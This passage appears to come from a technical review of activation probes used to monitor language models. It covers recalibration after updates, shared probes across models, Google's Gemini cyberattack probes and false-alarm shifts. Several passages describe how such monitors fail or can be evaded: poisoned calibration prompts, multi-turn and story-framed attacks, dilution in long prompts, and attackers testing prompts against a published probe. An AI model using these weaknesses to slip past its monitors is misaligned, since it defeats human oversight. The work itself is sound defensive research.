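Keeping the old probe takes the least work, but it still requires checking both AUROC and the false-alarm rate. If there are too many probes to check at once, Duan's predictor can help decide which to test first. It uses information available before anyone runs the updated model, such as the concept, the layer and the kind of update. For kinds of update not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for averages of past results. On a new model it was barely better than those averages (0.67 against 0.64).

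If the ranking is still good but the false-alarm rate has changed, resetting the threshold is enough. This takes about a thousand harmless prompts and no new labels. Across the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group, resetting brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. But the stored prompts need protection. If an attacker replaces 10 of 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, those ten make up the entire 1% allowed to score above the threshold. The new threshold is then so high that the probe catches fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

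If the ranking has become worse, the next option is to fit an adapter that maps the updated model's activations back to the old coordinates. This requires running unlabelled texts through both versions. Duan's maps repaired all 111 stale probes in a set of 216. The standard for a repair was lenient (recovering half the lost AUROC, or getting back above 0.70), but recovery was often nearly complete. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A map doesn't necessarily repair the threshold, though. After Shire and Kim fitted ridge maps, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so the threshold needs to be reset afterwards.

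The last option is to retrain the probe. This takes little more work than fitting a map when the probe detects a property of the text, such as toxicity, because the old labels still apply. But if it detects a property of the model, such as hallucination, someone has to label the updated model's answers first.

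## When does sharing save work over one probe per model?

For a text property, a shared design saves work only if it takes less effort than running the old labelled texts through each new model and fitting another linear probe, which is the simplest way to get a probe for that model. Fitting a logistic regression on 200 stored activations takes a fraction of a second, so even dozens of probes take only seconds to fit.

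### Building a dataset once

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue for building a labelled dataset once for each concept, then using it to train probes that take little compute on any new model. Besides their ambition set, they built sets for investigation (8,296 examples), democracy (10,270) and envy (15,350). They fitted probes for all four concepts on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 15, the ambition probes were right on 91% of test examples in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and on 89% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model.

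The labels took little human work. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and a prompted classifier relabelled them after matching human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples per concept. But the human labellers were students, some examples were subjective, and mistakes in a reused dataset carry over to every probe trained on it. A concept may also be easier to detect in these short generated texts than in real ones. A probe that read only the average of the input embeddings, before the model's first layer, reached 87% on ambition.

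Probes for different models can share a dataset but use different settings. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses one labelled dataset to train probes for insecure code on five models. For each model, it searches for the best layer, the best of four ways to combine tokens and the best of three penalty strengths. Searching every layer of a 32-layer model would mean 384 combinations, or 1,920 fits with five-fold cross-validation. These fits would still take little compute and need no new labels. The probes were 72% to 77% accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were close to chance.

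### When the labels can't be reused

The argument fails for model properties, because each new model needs its own labels. A shared detector could reduce the labeling. ACT-ViT reduced it for new tasks on a model that already had a trained adapter, but not clearly for a model it had not been trained on.

Sometimes the labels are still valid but the texts can't be passed on. A company may have a good set of attack prompts or private conversations that it can't give to other developers. It can rerun those texts on its own next model, so the problem arises mainly between organisations. The company could train the probe on an openly available reference model and publish only the probe's weights. Other developers could then use public text to fit maps from their own models to the reference model, but attackers could also test their prompts against the published probe.

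### The cost of one new model

Suppose a developer has 50 concepts, each with 200 labelled training texts, and wants to monitor a new model with a width of 3,072. Retraining means running all 10,000 texts through the model and fitting 50 probes. Each probe has 3,072 weights and an offset, so the 50 probes contain 153,650 numbers in total.

The alternative is to connect the model to the Universal Activation Bus and use 50 existing shared probes. The encoder and decoder adapters have 3,072 × 3,072 weights each, or 18.9 million together. Kim and colleagues used 100,000 matched positions by default, which is roughly 8,000 documents at about 12 positions per document, but 10,000 positions, or roughly 800 documents, were enough for near-perfect retrieval.

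| | Retrain 50 probes | Connect to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the new model to process | 10,000 labelled texts | 800 to 8,000 unlabelled documents, plus text for the normalisation |
| What to fit | 50 logistic regressions | One adapter pair |
| New weights | 154,000 | 18.9 million |
| New labels for text properties | None | None |
| New labels for model properties | 10,000 | None for training, if the shared probes transfer |

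The bus doesn't necessarily need less text than a per-model probe. Its documents are 600 to 4,000 characters long, or about 150 to 1,000 tokens at four characters per token. Eight thousand documents therefore contain 1.2 to 8 million tokens, compared with one million in 10,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each. The normalisation uses about 200,000 activations, which would take another 17,000 documents if each supplied 12. Someone also has to run the matched documents through the source models, unless the averages are already stored.

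Compute hardly matters at this scale. Running a million tokens through a model with 3.2 billion parameters takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly a minute on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The adapter's extra weights also don't slow monitoring much. The encoder needs about 9.4 million multiplications per activation, 0.3% of what such a model does per token, although the bus's shared network adds more.

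Checking the probes takes more work, and sharing doesn't remove it. With 20 positive and 20 negative texts, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to detect a collapsed probe but not a drop from 0.97 to 0.94. With 100 of each, the standard error is about 0.016. For a text property, a developer who has run 200 labelled texts through the new model to check a shared probe could use the same kind of data to train a new one, so sharing saves very little.

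### More concepts, more models, more labels

The bus's encoder alone has as many weights as 3,071 linear probes, so fifty concepts are far too few to make the bus smaller than per-model probes. Sharing a verbalizer or a dictionary with 32,768 labelled features saves much more work.

With more models, sharing makes it easier to add concepts. Suppose ten models are already connected to a shared space and someone wants a probe for a new concept. They could train one probe on the source models alone and use it on all ten, instead of running the texts through every model and fitting ten probes. This saves little compute, but it would help if different teams ran the models, or if the person with the labelled texts had no access to most of them.

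The number of labels depends mainly on what the probes detect. This table counts the labelled training examples needed for 50 concepts with 200 examples each, using separate probes:

| Models | All text properties | 40 text, 10 model properties | All model properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 28,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose instead that shared probes for the model properties were trained on four of the ten models, and that checking them on each of the other six took only 40 labelled answers per concept. The total number of labels would fall from 28,000 to 18,400 in the mixed case and from 100,000 to 52,000 if all the concepts were model properties. It would stay at 10,000 if all were text properties.

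So sharing could save the most work for model properties, but the evidence for transfer is weakest there. For example, the hallucination probes that Sudakov and colleagues moved between models had an average AUROC below 0.7.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the best public account of probes in a large commercial product. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The final training set had only 3,175 examples.

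The main difficulty was long prompts. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so it can miss an attack surrounded by harmless text. If 100 tokens of a million-token prompt score 5 and all the others score −1, the average is −0.9994. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to contain one high score.

Kramár and colleagues tried several ways around this. An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. Their preferred design computes this average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. They also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The table shows some of the results. Its last column combines nine error rates, with a heavy penalty for flagging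 ordinary prompts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
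| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The ten-token design was trained only on shorter prompts, yet it did almost as well as an attention probe that was trained on long ones and took 22 times as much compute to train. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes malicious, and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

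The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Combining the two gave a lower error than either alone, with the probe classifying the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handling the remaining 8% or so of prompts. A cheaper version of this combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the cost figures are more certain than the ranking.

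Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on Gemma-2-9B, but they trained new probes on other datasets and didn't transfer any trained probe between models. The design AlphaEvolve had found for Gemini had a median AUROC of 0.975 on Gemma, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. A good way of combining token scores can therefore be useful on a second model even if the probe's weights aren't.

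This is roughly what one would expect from a developer that owns both the model and the labelled prompts, since it can rerun 3,175 texts whenever the model changes. A shared probe would also add an untested step. Kim and colleagues fitted the bus's adapters on documents of at most 4,000 characters, far shorter than the prompts of more than 900,000 tokens in Google's tests.

### The same AUROC with many more false alarms

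Connecting a new model, like fine-tuning, can shift a probe's scores without changing the AUROC. For example, if every shared vector from the new model is off by the same amount d, every text's score moves by w·d.

If harmless texts have normally distributed scores, the effect on false alarms depends on the size of the shift and on how strict the threshold was:

| Intended false-alarm rate | After a shift of half a standard deviation | After a shift of one standard deviation |
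|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

At the strictest threshold, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by 18. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that means about 18,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

Real probes behave similarly. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the move from the base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, false alarms rose about 17-fold at a 1% threshold but only fivefold at 5%, averaged over random splits of the prompts. In 57 of 63 tests on later updates, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores alone explained the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5.

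The inputs can shift too, even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for jailbreaks on each of four chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The probes then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. Using only 200 prompts to set the threshold explains some of the excess, but probably not most of it. The probes had also seen other Dolly prompts as harmless examples in training, so the Dolly prompts used to set the threshold probably got unusually low scores.

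Setting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead lowered the false alarm rate to between 3% and 5%, but the probes then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, average detection over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71%. With false alarms limited to 1%, it was 36%, even though the average AUROC was 0.950.

These were all per-model probes, so the problem isn't limited to shared ones. A shared probe has one more possible source of shift, the adapter. Each connected model should therefore have its own threshold, set using harmless prompts like the ones its users send. Someone still has to make sure those prompts are harmless.

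### What a fair comparison needs

Published comparisons between shared and per-model probes often change several things at once. A fair test would give every probe the same layers, texts and number of labels from the new model. Researchers who search for the best layer for one kind of probe should run the same search for the other.

Choosing a layer can use labels even when no new probe is trained. Sudakov and colleagues report results for two ways of transferring probes. In the first, they keep the old model's best probe. In the second, they apply the old model's probes from every layer to the converted activations and pick the one with the best validation score. The second method is reasonable for someone who has labelled examples from the new model, but its results don't show how a probe performs without them.

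For a detector with a trunk, the new model needs at least these five versions:

| Detector | Labels from other models | Labels from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Yes |
| Trunk and adapter trained from scratch | No | Yes |
| Frozen random trunk, new adapter | No | Yes |
| Frozen trained trunk, new adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen trained trunk, adapter fitted without labels | Yes | No |

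The richer detector helps if a trunk trained from scratch beats the linear probe, and the other models' labels help if the frozen trained trunk also beats the one trained from scratch. The ACT-ViT experiments did not include the random trunk as a control, or a trunk trained on a single model with as many labelled examples as the shared trunk had in total. The test should also include a text-only baseline.

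Repeating the test with 0, 50, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 labels would show where sharing stops being useful. Testing only with a large number of labels can miss a real saving, because a per-model probe may perform as well as the shared one once it has enough labels.

The held-out models should be entirely new to the shared part, and some should come from new families. There should also be many of them, because thousands of test texts can't make up for having few models. Suppose the shared detector's AUROC differs from the per-model probe's by +0.02, −0.01, +0.01, −0.03 and 0 on five new models. The average difference is −0.002, with a 95% interval of about −0.026 to +0.022, which is too wide to tell whether sharing raises or lowers AUROC by 0.01. Closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

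Any detector that contains a neural network needs to be trained with several random seeds. On the Gemma datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that the best of 100 seeds had an AUROC 0.011 higher than the median seed, averaged over their designs. This difference is as large as the average gain from joint training in ACT-ViT. Choosing the best seed by test score for only one of the methods being compared could therefore produce a similar gain even if the methods were equally good.

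The linear baseline needs just as much care. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on those datasets, far below the 0.944 of the logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Comparing a shared detector with the weaker baseline would exaggerate its advantage.

A comparison of shared and per-model probes should include AUROC, as well as the false-alarm rate and the share of positives caught at a threshold set in advance.

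### Choosing a design

The table applies only if the developer can read the new model's activations. The options that rely on a map or a shared space also require the models to align well enough, which the developer can test for each concept with a few labelled texts.

| Situation | Design to try first |
|---|---|
| Text property, with labelled texts available | A separate linear probe for each model |
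| Text property, with a trained probe available but not its texts | A ridge map to the probe's original model |
| Many connected models and a steady supply of new concepts | A shared space with adapters fitted without labels |
| A large labelled feature dictionary or a verbalizer | A map or adapter to the existing tool |
| Model property, with plenty of labelled answers from each model | A separate detector for each model |
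| Model property, with few labels for a new task on a connected model | A shared trunk, compared with a linear probe on the same labels |
| An updated version of the same model | The old probe with a new threshold, then a label-free map of the kind Duan tested if its ranking is worse |
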